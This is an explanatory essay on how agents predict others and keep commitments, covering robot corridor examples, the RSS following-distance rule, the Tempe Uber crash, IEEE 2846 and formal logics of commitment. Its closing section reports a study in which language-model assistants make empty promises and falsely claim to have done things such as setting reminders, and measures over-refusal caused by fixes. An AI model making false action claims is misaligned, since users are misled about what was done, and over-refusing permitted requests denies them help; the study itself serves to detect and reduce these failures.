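Then B unexpectedly goes. The weight on the higher β falls to 0.0095/(0.0095 + 0.025), or about 28%, and the probability that B waits next time falls to 0.63. This one surprise is enough to make A stop entering, and B would have to wait six times in a row before A could enter again.

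Even at β = 0, however, the forecast is not a reachable set. Someone who chooses left or right at random ten times has a 1 in 1,024 chance of going left every time, so the planner gives the far left very little probability, even though a person running for a bus may go straight there. The method reduces the danger of a bad model, but it can't provide the guarantee of a worst-case calculation.

The planner also has to repeat the calculation for whole paths whenever the person moves. *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* continued this work, and *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) runs the Bayesian updating on faster hardware.

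### The distance to the car ahead

On roads, vehicles can use a worst case that is limited by assumptions about how others drive. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, propose such a model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which they developed at the company Mobileye. Its rule for following another car gives the smallest safe gap d:

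d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2c)

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. Here v is the speed of the car behind and w is the speed of the car ahead. The car behind takes a time ρ to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to a, and then brakes at b or harder. The car ahead may brake at up to c.

Two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), one behind the other. The car behind accelerates at 2 m/s² during its response time of 0.5 s, then brakes at 4 m/s². It travels 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 metres before braking and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 21²/8 = 55.1 metres to stop, for a total of 65.4 metres. The gap it needs is this total minus the stopping distance of the car ahead.

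| Assumed braking of the car ahead | Its stopping distance | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 50 m | 15.4 m |
| 8 m/s² | 25 m | 40.4 m |
| 10 m/s² | 20 m | 45.4 m |
| stops instantly | 0 m | 65.4 m |

The speeds and the abilities of the car behind are the same in every row. The results differ only because its planner makes different assumptions about the other driver.

Suppose the planner keeps a gap of 15.4 metres because drivers seldom brake harder than 4 m/s², and the driver ahead brakes at 8 m/s² to avoid a child in the road. If the car behind does what the formula allows, it hits the car ahead after about 2.2 seconds, at a closing speed of nearly 12 m/s. A rule against braking hard without good reason would not help, because a child in the road is a good reason. Guarding against an instant stop would require a gap of 65 metres, and on a busy road other cars would keep moving into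 it.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as a set of rules that would prevent all accidents if every car followed them. It interprets the rules as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof that cars under RSS do not collide in the direction of travel. Such a proof applies only while the cars stay within the model's limits. Neither the proof nor a rule can establish that a real driver will brake at no more than 8 m/s².

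### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was crossing away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

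Uber's software classified each object it detected and predicted its path from the usual goal of that class and the object's earlier positions. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the usual goal was to move along the lane with the traffic. The software gave objects classed as "other" no goal and treated them as stationary. It also gave no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from such a pedestrian's observed speed and direction that she would cross, but only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

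It never did so. Each time it changed her class, it also discarded her earlier positions.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | along that lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
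| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the left of the car |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but then held back from braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that Uber wanted to prevent extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms. Here the precaution delayed the response to a real hazard, and the car was still travelling at 39 mph when it was about to hit her.

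I think the software used the rule about lanes as a prediction more clearly than the rule about crossing. At least three times, it predicted that the woman would travel along the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle should, while she was walking across it. Arizona also requires people who cross outside a crosswalk to give way to vehicles, and NTSB found that the design made no allowance for jaywalking. But giving pedestrians a crossing goal would have done little to help her, because the software never classed her as a pedestrian. (One passage of the report attributes the misclassification to the missing crosswalk, but NTSB's later analysis treats the two as separate problems.)

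The NTSB named the human operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, as she had been looking at her phone. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate safety procedures and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, which drugs may have influenced. These other causes make it hard to judge the prediction method from this crash alone.

The company had evidence that people crossed at such places. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they had met jaywalkers, and the company had trained them for such encounters. The law did not justify ignoring jaywalkers either, since Arizona also requires drivers to take due care to avoid colliding with any pedestrian on any roadway, including pedestrians who are breaking the rules.

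A reachable set based on ordinary walking speed would have included the car's path from the start, because the woman walked there in 5.6 seconds. The car was about 107 metres away when it first detected her, and steady braking at less than 2 m/s² would have stopped it in time. The car could have slowed a little at once and waited for better evidence before braking fully.

Uber later added crossing outside a crosswalk to the goals its software could assign to pedestrians, kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But the new software also classified her correctly, so the simulation does not show how much the new goal contributed.

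### Reasonably foreseeable behaviour

IEEE 2846, a standard that the engineering association IEEE published in April 2022, covers the assumptions about other road users that developers build into automated vehicles. In slides from shortly before publication, IEEE (2022) defines reasonably foreseeable behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". Developers therefore don't have to consider every action that is technically possible.

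The definition does not require behaviour to be lawful. The intersection scenarios include road users who violate the right of way and others who give it up, and the pedestrian scenario includes people who cross against the signal. However, the slides limit the pedestrian scenario to people in, near or entering a crosswalk, so it would not clearly have covered the Tempe crash.

For each scenario, the standard lists the quantities that a developer must make assumptions about, such as speed, braking and response time. When one car follows another, the developer must assume a maximum braking rate for the vehicle ahead, which is the c in the RSS formula. The slides give this limit only as a symbol, but they cite a German regulation that allows developers to assume at most 10 m/s², which corresponds to the 45.4-metre gap in the table above.

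The pedestrian speed a planner assumes can matter as much as the choice of method. A literature review that accompanies the standard lists measured speeds, including an average of 1.5 m/s at a crosswalk without signals, a maximum of 4.6 m/s for jaywalkers at an intersection, and a maximum of 12.4 m/s for running jaywalkers. At these speeds, a pedestrian covers about 3, 9 and 25 metres in two seconds. A planner that uses the average will fail to account for many people who are in a hurry, while one that uses the highest speed will treat almost everybody near the road as a threat.

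IEEE has since published a recommended practice, IEEE 3321-2024, on choosing such values and updating them as a situation develops. An amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025, covers more scenarios and types of road user, as IEEE (2024) had planned. The IEEE working group excludes errors of perception and prediction from the scope of both the original standard and the amendment. A developer could therefore make every assumption on the list and still build software that discards a pedestrian's past positions each time it reclassifies her.

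## What is it for an agent to be committed?

In the corridor example, B has promised A that it will wait, whereas the driver ahead of an automated car has promised nothing, so the car's developers have to assume how hard that driver may brake. Researchers disagree about what B's commitment consists of. Some think it is an attitude B has to its own plans, some think it is a limit on the moves that remain open to B, and others think it is an obligation B has to A.

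### Keeping one's own plan

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*, start with an agent that has promised nobody anything and simply sticks to a goal. Write Goal(x, p) for "p is true in every future that x has chosen to pursue". A persistent goal is then:

PGoal(x, p) = Goal(x, later p) ∧ Bel(x, ¬p) ∧ before(Bel(x, p) ∨ Bel(x, never p), ¬Goal(x, later p))

If x is robot A and p is "A has crossed", the three clauses mean:

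- A has chosen to pursue a future in which it crosses later.
- A believes that it has not crossed yet.
- Before A drops the goal, it must come to believe either that it has crossed or that it never will.

The third clause contains the commitment. A may not drop the goal just because a more attractive job has come up, or even because the customer has cancelled the delivery. Cohen and Levesque call such an agent fanatical. They also define a weaker commitment that depends on a reason q, such as "the customer still wants the parcel". A may then also drop the goal when it believes that q is false.

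"Intention Is Choice with Commitment" illustrates the problem with a household robot called Willie, whose owner asks it for a beer. Willie agrees but does something else, so the owner sends it back to the manufacturer for lack of commitment. After a repair, it brings a beer even though the owner has told it not to bother. After another repair, it fetches the last bottle in the house, smashes it on the way, and explains that it may drop a commitment that has become impossible.

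A persistent goal rules out Willie's first failure, and a reason such as "the owner still wants a beer" rules out the second. The requirement that an agent's goals be consistent rules out the third. As long as Willie has chosen a future in which the beer arrives, it cannot also choose one in which no beer ever arrives.

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, distinguish agents by when they give up an intention.

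| Type of agent | It keeps an intention until |
|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has succeeded |
| Single-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes success is possible |
| Open-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or success is no longer among its goals |

Suppose a cart breaks down in the corridor and A can't tell whether anyone will ever move it. If A is blindly committed, it still intends to cross. If A is single-minded, it drops the intention because it no longer believes it can get across. Cohen and Levesque's agent would keep its goal, because it doesn't believe crossing is impossible either.

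None of these definitions specifies how often an agent should check whether its situation has changed, and checking takes time. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) measured how the frequency of replanning affects performance in Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes open and close. An agent scores by reaching a hole before it closes, and its effectiveness is its score divided by the highest possible score. A cautious agent replanned after every step, a normal one after four steps, and a bold one only when it had finished its plan. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, while cautious agents did better when it changed fast, provided that planning took little time.

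Suppose, for example, that a hole is eight steps away, each step takes 1 unit of time, and making a plan takes 2. The bold agent plans once and arrives after 2 + 8 = 10 units. The normal agent plans twice and arrives after 12, and the cautious agent plans before every step and arrives after 8 × 3 = 24. If the hole stays open for 15 units, the cautious agent arrives too late. But if the hole closes after the second step, the bold agent still walks the remaining six steps to where it was.

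Kinny and Georgeff also found that a bold agent did better if it replanned when its target hole disappeared. This is close to single-minded commitment, since the agent keeps to its plan unless it becomes pointless.

### Committing to a strategy

An agent's commitment to a plan also affects what other agents can achieve. ATL can describe these abilities, but an agent in ATL can abandon its strategy whenever a formula contains a second claim about ability.

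Jamroga, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, in *Intentions and Strategies in Game-Like Scenarios*, give an example with three agents who share a rocket. Agent 1 can load cargo, unload it or fly the rocket, agent 2 can unload or fly, and agent 3 can load or refuel. In ATL, agents 2 and 3 can keep the rocket in London for ever, and at every moment they are still able to get it to Paris. The corridor has the same feature:

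⟨⟨A⟩⟩G(A is at its end ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X ¬(A is at its end))

This is true at the start. A's strategy is to wait forever, and in every round it could drive off instead. Both parts are reasonable as statements about A's options, but A cannot both wait forever and drive off.

In *Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies*, Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga describe the opposite case, an agent that wants to be able to use a shared resource whenever it needs to. In their model, the agent can take the resource only once. It is still true in ATL that the agent can always keep the resource available, because it can do so by never taking it.

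The proposed remedy is to make strategies irrevocable. When a group of agents chooses a strategy, the model is updated so that each agent in the group has only the action the strategy prescribes in each state, and the rest of the formula is evaluated in the updated model. The corridor formula is then false, because if A's strategy guarantees that A is always at its end of the corridor, A never leaves that end in any remaining play.

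Irrevocable strategies suit questions about the design of a program. Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga (2008), in *Strategic Commitment and Release in Logics for Multi-Agent Systems*, consider an operating system that should make it impossible for any processes to crash the computer, even together. In the corridor, the corresponding requirement on B's program is

⟨⟨B⟩⟩G ¬⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩F crash

This is false in standard ATL, because A and B together can always crash at the start, whatever strategy B's designer intended. It is true with irrevocable strategies, because if B's program always waits at the start, no choice by A leads to a crash.

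### What B's commitment gives A

*A Logic for Strategic Reasoning* (van der Hoek, Jamroga and Wooldridge, 2005) adds a commitment operator to ATL to form CATL. The formula C_i(σ, φ) means "if agent i committed to strategy σ, then φ would hold". A program can test the formula by deleting every transition in which i deviates from σ, then checking φ in the remaining model. This takes time proportional to the number of transitions times the length of the formula.

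Let σ be B's strategy of waiting at the start and going once A is across. The table shows what changes if B commits to σ.

| Claim at the start | Without the commitment | If B commits to σ |
|---|---|---|
| A can guarantee that it is across after one round | false | true |
| No combination of choices ever leads to a crash | false | true |
| B can guarantee that A is not across after one round | true | false |
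| A and B together can get B across first | true | false |

In the first row, C_B(σ, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X(A is across)), B's commitment to σ gives A a guarantee that A could not get from its own actions or from any forecast. B gives up the power to stop A, and the two robots can no longer send B first, even if both would later prefer to.

In the rocket example, agents 2 and 3 cannot guarantee that the cargo reaches Paris, because agent 1 can interfere. If agent 1 commits to doing nothing, they can guarantee it by having agent 3 load and refuel the rocket and agent 2 fly and unload it. The formula that expresses this is hypothetical, so it can be true even if agent 1 has made no commitment. A planner needs a separate record of which commitments agents have made.

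Deleting transitions also represents a commitment as an inability. A planner that used the updated model as its record of B's abilities would conclude that B cannot break its promise.

Jamroga and his co-authors avoid this by marking the actions an agent intends instead of deleting the others. Their operator (str_B σ) marks the actions in σ as B's intended ones, and Ph restores every physically possible action. The following formula is true in the corridor:

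(str_B σ)(⟨⟨A⟩⟩X(A is across) ∧ ¬Ph ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X(A is across))

A can guarantee a crossing if B does what it intends, but not if B might do anything it physically can. Jamroga and colleagues thus separate ability from intention, but intentions in their logic aren't binding, because an agent's new intention replaces its old one. CATL does have binding commitments, but an agent can never get out of them.

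### Release

Real commitments usually end. In an example from the 2008 paper by Ågotnes and colleagues, two researchers, Alex and Bob, agree not to start any other paper until they have submitted their joint one. If Bob leaves research for a well-paid job before then, Alex has no reason to stay bound. If Chris asks Bob to write a paper with him while that agreement holds, Bob can't start yet, but he can already commit to starting once he and Alex have finished.

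Ågotnes and colleagues therefore suggest that a commitment should last until the goal is achieved or can no longer be achieved. They note the resemblance to Cohen and Levesque's work, but there an agent may drop a persistent goal when it *believes* the goal is out of reach, whereas in these logics the goal must actually be out of reach. If A wrongly believes that the corridor has closed for good, A may drop a persistent goal but not a commitment of this kind.

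Automatic release turns out to be hard to define. In ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Fφ, the group C would be free once φ is true, but the formula ends there, so the release has no effect. The paper proposes writing the release into the formula instead. The operator ⟨⟨C/θ⟩⟩ψ means that C has a strategy which guarantees ψ if C follows it until θ is true and then gives it up. B's promise fits this form well:

⟨⟨B/A is across⟩⟩G ¬crash

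B waits until A has crossed and may then take any action, and the robots never crash. But if A never crosses, B has to wait forever. The promise in the corridor also lets A release B, so θ would have to include a fact such as "A has released B".

### What one agent owes another

A fact such as "A has released B" involves two parties. Nobody but Alex can drop Alex's private plan, but A can end B's promise with a single message. Singh (1999), in *An Ontology for Commitments in Multiagent Systems*, treats a social commitment as a relation between a debtor and a creditor. In the form that became usual in later work, it has four parts:

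C(debtor, creditor, condition, content)

The debtor owes the creditor the content once the condition is true. Suppose B had promised to wait if A signalled by 9:50. The commitment would be C(B, A, A signals by 9:50, B stays out until A has crossed). If A doesn't signal in time, the commitment lapses and B has not broken it.

| Event | Who brings it about | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | debtor | B makes the promise by radio |
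| Discharge | debtor | A signals, and B stays out until A has crossed |
| Violation | debtor | A signals, and B drives in before A has crossed |
| Release | creditor | A radios that B need not wait |
| Delegation | debtor | another robot takes over B's duty |

Delegation doesn't suit every promise. B can hardly delegate its duty to stay out of the corridor, but if it had promised to keep other robots out, it could ask robot D to guard the entrance. The creditor can also assign its claim to another agent, so A could give its place in the queue to a colleague. Singh lets a debtor cancel a commitment, though other rules may limit this, for example by requiring compensation. In AGENT-0, by contrast, a commitment could disappear from the debtor's database without the creditor learning of it.

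*A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses similar records for agents built on language models. An agent that delegates work to another creates a record of the outcome it wants and the terms, including when the work starts, what counts as finished, and the permissions and budget. The other agent owes nothing while the record is in the "requested" state. Once it accepts, the record becomes "agreed" and it must do the work. Any change to the terms needs a new agreement.

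The delegating agent must also monitor the work, step in if something goes wrong, and check the evidence before the commitment counts as discharged. In Singh's account, delegation moves the debtor's role to a new agent, but here an agent that delegates work it has promised to somebody else still owes that work and must find a replacement if the new agent fails.

Nguyen and colleagues report that their method beats other ways of coordinating agents by up to 18.7 points in task performance and by 10.2 points on a responsibility score. The score averages four measures: how often agents report a failed tool call, how often they change course after one, how often the change works, and how much of the task they complete. It is a reasonable measure of how agents handle failures, but it is weak evidence of whether they keep a promise when they could gain by breaking it.

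### Committing together

Suppose robots A and B are carrying a long beam, and A finds that its battery won't last. If each robot has only a persistent goal of its own, A now believes the goal is impossible, so it can drop the goal and drive away without violating the definition, leaving B with the other end.

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) defines a joint persistent goal. The members of a team with such a goal mutually believe that it is not yet achieved and that they all want to achieve it. A member who privately concludes that the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant may stop working towards it, but must then adopt a new goal of making that conclusion mutually believed. A team jointly intends an action if it has a joint persistent goal of doing the action together, with everyone believing throughout that they are doing so.

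A therefore has to tell B about its battery. Over a radio that loses messages, this duty might never end, because mutual belief has infinitely many levels, as common knowledge does. In practice, the robots would have to assume by default that an acknowledged message has established mutual belief.

In *Collaborative Plans for Complex Group Action*, Grosz and Kraus (1996) build their SharedPlans account from individual intentions and mutual beliefs, without a separate joint intention. The group agrees on a recipe for the whole task. Each part goes to a member or subgroup that intends *to* do it, while the others intend *that* it succeed. For example, if B is to turn the beam at the corner, A intends that B succeed, so it leaves B enough space. A SharedPlan can be partial, leaving some steps undecided, as long as the group is committed to working them out.

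*A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments* (Cignarale and Rincon Galeana, 2026) focuses on what a group has agreed and leaves aside its members' intentions. In this logic, D_G φ means that group G is jointly committed to φ. A configuration is one way the commitments may stand. D_G φ is true in a configuration if and only if every member of G takes part in it and φ is true in every configuration where the members of G have the same commitments as in the first.

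In the main example, Alex invites Baldo and Carla to a party, and Baldo accepts. If Carla replies that she isn't coming, all three are jointly committed to a party without her. If she doesn't reply, Alex and Baldo are committed to coming, but Carla has no commitment either way. If all three accept, but only in private conversations between two people, there are three commitments between pairs and none that binds the whole group. A planner that recorded only who is coming would miss these differences.

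Cignarale and Rincon Galeana assume that agents keep their commitments, so their logic includes the axiom that if D_G φ is true, so is φ. At any single moment, the logic therefore cannot represent a case where B is committed to waiting but drives in anyway, which Singh's scheme treats as a violation. Cignarale and Rincon Galeana add a second, dynamic logic for commitments that change, and leave unfaithful agents to future work.

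### Mental state or public relation

For Cohen and Levesque, the commitment is a fact about B's mind, or about the parts of its program that play that role. In *Agent Communication Languages* (1998), Singh objects that nobody outside an agent can check such facts. One communication standard he criticizes, from the industry body FIPA, allows an agent to inform others of something only if the agent believes it. If robots from different manufacturers share the corridor, A's owner cannot tell whether B's program meets such a condition.

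The public relation is much easier to check. Anybody with the message log and a camera on the corridor can establish that B promised to wait, that A did not release B from the promise, and that B drove in before A had crossed, without knowing what B believed or wanted. For the same reason, B cannot escape the commitment by showing that it never meant to keep it.

But a log doesn't show what B is going to do. If B's program stores the promise and never uses it, the public commitment is still valid, but B will behave as it did before. An engineer with access to the program can find that fault before anything goes wrong, by checking that the promise leads to an intention to wait and that B drops this intention only when it should. Cohen and Levesque's definition describes this kind of fact.

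The log can also be incomplete. If A's message releasing B gets lost, A's copy shows B as free while B's copy still shows B as bound. A public relation therefore needs an agreed rule for when a message takes effect, for example when the other side acknowledges it.

B's manufacturer needs an account of commitment as a mental state, because something has to make B wait. A needs commitment as a public relation, to establish what B owes it. Either can exist without the other, because B may intend to wait without having promised anything, or promise to wait without intending to.

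### How a promise can give others more options

B's promise helped A by removing a danger. A commitment can also help by telling somebody what their own actions will do. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, study robots whose aim is to increase people's ability to reach whatever goals they may have. In one of their worked games, a robot can do either of two tasks, say making tea or making coffee, and doesn't know which one a person wants. It can:

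- make one of the drinks at once
- commit to making tea if she presses button 1 and coffee if she presses button 2, or the other way round
- promise nothing, wait for her to press a button, and respond according to a plan she doesn't know.

To measure her power, Heitzig and Potham take the probability that she gets each drink if she wants it, apply an exponent greater than 1 to each probability, and add the results. The table uses an exponent of 2, as their simulations do, and assumes that she presses the right button 90% of the time when she knows which it is. The last column is the base-2 logarithm of the sum.

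| What the robot does | Chance of tea if she wants tea | Chance of coffee if she wants coffee | Sum of squares | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes tea at once | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Follows a secret plan for the buttons | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Commits to what the buttons do | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.62 | 0.7 |

The robot may respond to the buttons in the same way in the last two rows. Under the secret plan, one of the buttons would get her tea, but she doesn't know which, so she is in the same position as the player with two face-down cards. The commitment gives her a strategy she knows will work.

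This helps only if she can use the information. If she presses the right button less than about 71% of the time, the sum falls below 1, and by this measure the robot should just make one of the drinks. She must also learn what the robot has committed to, so a promise stored only in its memory would not help her.

Heitzig and Potham model people as expecting the worst action that the robot has not ruled out. They say this is "not for realism" but to give the robot a reason to make commitments. In this game the assumption makes no difference, because the person would still have to guess if she considered both responses to a button equally likely. The game also assumes that once she has pressed a button, the robot can take only the action it promised. This assumption matters more, because it means the game shows the value of a commitment that the robot cannot break.

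## When may another agent rely on a commitment?

B can break its promise, unlike the robot in Heitzig and Potham's game. Its brakes may fail, its program may lose its record of the promise, or it may be late and benefit from not waiting. So before A enters the corridor, it has to estimate how likely B is to keep its promise.

### Promises with a probability

In a probabilistic commitment, the provider (the debtor) undertakes to act so that a condition is true at time T with probability at least p. The recipient (the creditor) plans using T and p. *Efficient Querying for Cooperative Probabilistic Commitments* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2021) describes each agent with a separate Markov decision process (MDP), which lists the agent's possible states, its actions, the probability of each next state, and the reward for each step. The two models share one fact, u, which only the provider can change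 but which affects what the recipient can do.

Suppose B is inside the corridor at 9:48, and A wants it out by 9:50. B's model covers its load, its speed and the floor ahead. A's model covers A's own position and deliveries, plus the fact u, "B is out of the corridor". If B makes the commitment, it may use only strategies that satisfy

Pr(u is true at T) ≥ p

B can choose whichever of these suits it best. B can also calculate the highest p it can promise. It replaces its usual rewards with a reward of 1 if u is true at T and 0 otherwise, then finds the strategy with the highest expected reward. That expected reward is the strategy's probability of success, and so the highest p. For example, the way out might be clear with probability 0.7, in which case B gets out in time with probability 0.95. Otherwise a pallet is in the way, and B's best chance is 0.5. The highest p is then 0.7 × 0.95 +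 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815, so B can promise 0.8 but not 0.9.

For a fixed deadline T, a higher probability p never makes the commitment worth more to B, because it leaves B fewer strategies, and never makes it worth less to A. Agents that want the highest total value can agree on a commitment in a short exchange. For example, B offers to be out by 9:50 with probability 0.8, which is worth 3 to B, or by 9:55 with probability 0.95, which is worth 5 to B. If these offers are worth 6 and 5 to A, the totals are 9 and 10, so A picks the 9:55 offer. B must report its own values truthfully for this to work, and it has less reason to do so if it cares only about its own reward.

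### Guaranteed outcomes and good faith

Suppose B promises a 0.8 probability of getting out by 9:50 and then encounters the pallet. Its chance of getting out in time is now 0.5, and no strategy can raise it back to 0.8. Zhang, Singh and Durfee (2017) point out in *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making* that this can happen to a provider that has respected its commitment from the start.

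If B is still inside at 9:50, a log that records only outcomes shows a broken promise. *On the Trustworthy Fulfillment of Commitments* (Durfee and Singh, 2016) proposes judging the provider by its strategy instead. B acted in good faith if it followed a strategy that, given what it knew, would get it out by 9:50 with probability at least 0.8. By this standard, B kept its commitment even though the pallet held it up, while a robot that ignored its promise and got out by luck would have broken its commitment.

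The provider may also be unsure what kind of environment it is in. The 2017 paper requires the promised probability to hold in every environment the provider considers possible. Suppose that on another trip B would get out in time with probability 0.95 on a dry floor and 0.8 on a wet one, and B doesn't know which it will find. B may promise at most 0.8. If B thought a dry floor 60% likely and promised the average, 0.89, the probability on a wet floor would still be only 0.8, less than B had promised A.

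Good faith is hard to verify because A sees what B does but not the strategy behind it. A therefore needs a long record of B's actions, or access to B's program, to distinguish bad faith from bad luck.

### The threshold and the penalty

A crossing gains A 1 and a collision loses it 20, so going is worthwhile for A only if B's promise raises the probability that B will wait to more than 0.952. A's estimate of that probability also depends on how sure A is that B will keep the promise. Suppose B promises to wait with probability 0.98. A is 80% sure that B will follow a strategy that achieves this, and otherwise expects B to wait at its usual rate of 0.7. A's estimate is then 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.924, so A should stay out. A would have to be a little over 90% sure that B will follow such a strategy before entering.

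Now suppose B owes A 15 if it breaks the promise. A then loses only 5 in a collision, so going is worthwhile if the probability p that B waits satisfies p − 5(1 − p) > 0, which means p > 5/6 (about 0.833). If p is 0.9, A expects to gain 0.9 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, so it goes. A collision still happens in one crossing out of ten, because the payment shifts part of A's loss to B without making a collision less likely.

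Compensation from B can even lead A to take a risk that is bad for the two robots together. On average, A gains 0.4 and B pays 1.5, a joint loss of 1.1 before counting any damage to B. If B owed the full 20, A would gain by entering however unlikely B was to wait. The prospect of paying may make B wait more often, but only if B's program takes the payment into account when it chooses an action, and it can't prevent failures caused by faulty brakes.

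### Keeping a condition true

B's promise to leave is an achievement commitment, which is a promise to make a condition true. Its promise to wait is a maintenance commitment, because the corridor is already free of B and B has to keep it free until A has crossed. Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith treat maintenance commitments as a separate kind of social commitment in *Maintenance of Social Commitments in Multiagent Systems*.

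For the provider, achievement and maintenance commitments are nearly the same, since each sets a minimum probability that condition u is true at time T. Earlier researchers had found it harder to coordinate on maintenance. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Modeling Probabilistic Commitments for Maintenance Is Inherently Harder than for Achievement*, trace this difficulty to the recipient, who knows the probability at T but has to guess when before T the condition might change. The earlier researchers had assumed that the difficulty lay with the provider.

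*Risk-aware analysis for interpretations of probabilistic achievement and maintenance commitments* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2023) illustrates this with a recipient on a line of positions numbered 0 to 9. The recipient starts at 3, has 10 steps, and loses 1 for every step until it reaches either end. The provider controls a gate between positions 0 and 1.

In the achievement case, the gate is closed, and the provider promises to open it by step 6. A cautious recipient assumes the gate will not open earlier, so it walks to the right-hand end and loses 6. If the gate opens at step 2, the recipient could have gone left and lost only 3. Its caution made it lose 3 more, which is the difference between its losses when the gate is always closed and when it is always open. Under some simplifying assumptions, caution never adds more than that difference to its loss, because the only possible surprise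 is that the gate opens early.

In the maintenance case, the gate is open, and the provider promises only a tiny probability that it will still be open at step 4. The cautious recipient assumes the gate will close at once and steps right. The gate stays open. In the recipient's model, the gate could close only at the first step or after step 4, so the recipient now expects it to stay open until then and turns back. The gate closes at step 4, when the recipient is one position away. The recipient no longer has time to reach the other end, so it loses 10, but it would have lost 3 if it had walked straight to the left.

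Zhang and colleagues tried five ways of filling in the missing probabilities. Under all five, the loss for maintenance commitments could exceed the limit for achievement commitments. They claim in the abstract to prove that no limit is possible, but in the body of the paper they say only that they believe no method achieves one.

The same problem arises in the corridor. Suppose A needs 4 seconds to cross, and B promises that it will still be outside in 5 seconds with probability 0.9. A plans to watch for one second and then go if B hasn't moved. If B's failures all come in the first second, A sees them and stays out, and the plan is worth 0.9. If they all come later, A is already inside, and the plan is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1. A can't tell from the promised probability alone which case is closer to the truth.

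A second probability would solve this problem. If B also gives a 0.91 probability of still being outside after one second, only one percentage point of the risk falls during the crossing, and the plan is worth 0.9 − 0.01 × 20 = 0.7. The 2020 paper tested this solution in a simulation where the provider's movements could open or close a gate. When the provider also gave the probabilities for the first step and the halfway point, the recipient's losses fell sharply for maintenance commitments and less for achievement commitments. However, the provider then has less freedom to change its plan as it learns more.

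### Promises that nothing can carry out

Durfee and Singh assume that the provider's model of its own situation is accurate, and leave aside agents that promise what they are inherently incapable of doing. Some assistants built on language models do exactly that. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, give the example of a chatbot that promises a reminder tomorrow although it will not run again until the user writes. They call a promise empty if nothing in the agent's tools or runtime can carry it out. There are three types of failure:

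- A capability failure means that no tool performs the action, as when an agent without email promises to email a summary.
- A temporal failure means that the action falls due when the agent isn't running, and it has no scheduler to start it.
- An agentive failure means that somebody else has to act and the agent cannot delegate to them, as when a chatbot promises that a colleague will call back.

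An empty promise is empty from the moment the agent makes it, so an engineer can detect it from the agent's setup before the deadline. The study also counts two related failures. In a false action claim, the agent says it has set a reminder when it has not. In an unanchored promise, the agent has the right tool and promises to act, but never makes the call that would arrange the action.

Tang and colleagues gave each model 293 requests, such as to remind the user about the rent or to report when a software test finishes. They used five setups: no tools, basic tools such as a clock and a calculator, and the basic tools plus either a scheduler, a memory or a way to pass work to human staff. With no tools and no information about their runtime, four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9% of responses, making empty promises in 37.2% and false action claims in 8.7%. Under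 the same conditions, the frontier model GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4%. It mostly avoided failure by declining the request or telling users how to get the result themselves.

That comparison is not controlled, because GPT-6.1 Sol judged all the responses, including its own, and ran with some reasoning while the open models ran with none. The automatic checker also tends to flag too many replies. If every false alarm of the kind human annotators found counts as a success, the open models' rate is still at least 31.5%. The rate varies widely by request, from 18.8% for monitoring to 82.0% for remembering something until a later conversation.

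Tang and colleagues tested three fixes on the open models. The first states the facts about the runtime in the system prompt. The second, a capability card, adds an instruction to call the right tool or say no. The third runs the checker on each reply and has the model rewrite any that fail. Over-refusal means declining a request that the agent could have carried out, so it cannot occur where there are no tools. The table gives changes in percentage points.

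| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Over-refusal, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Capability card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

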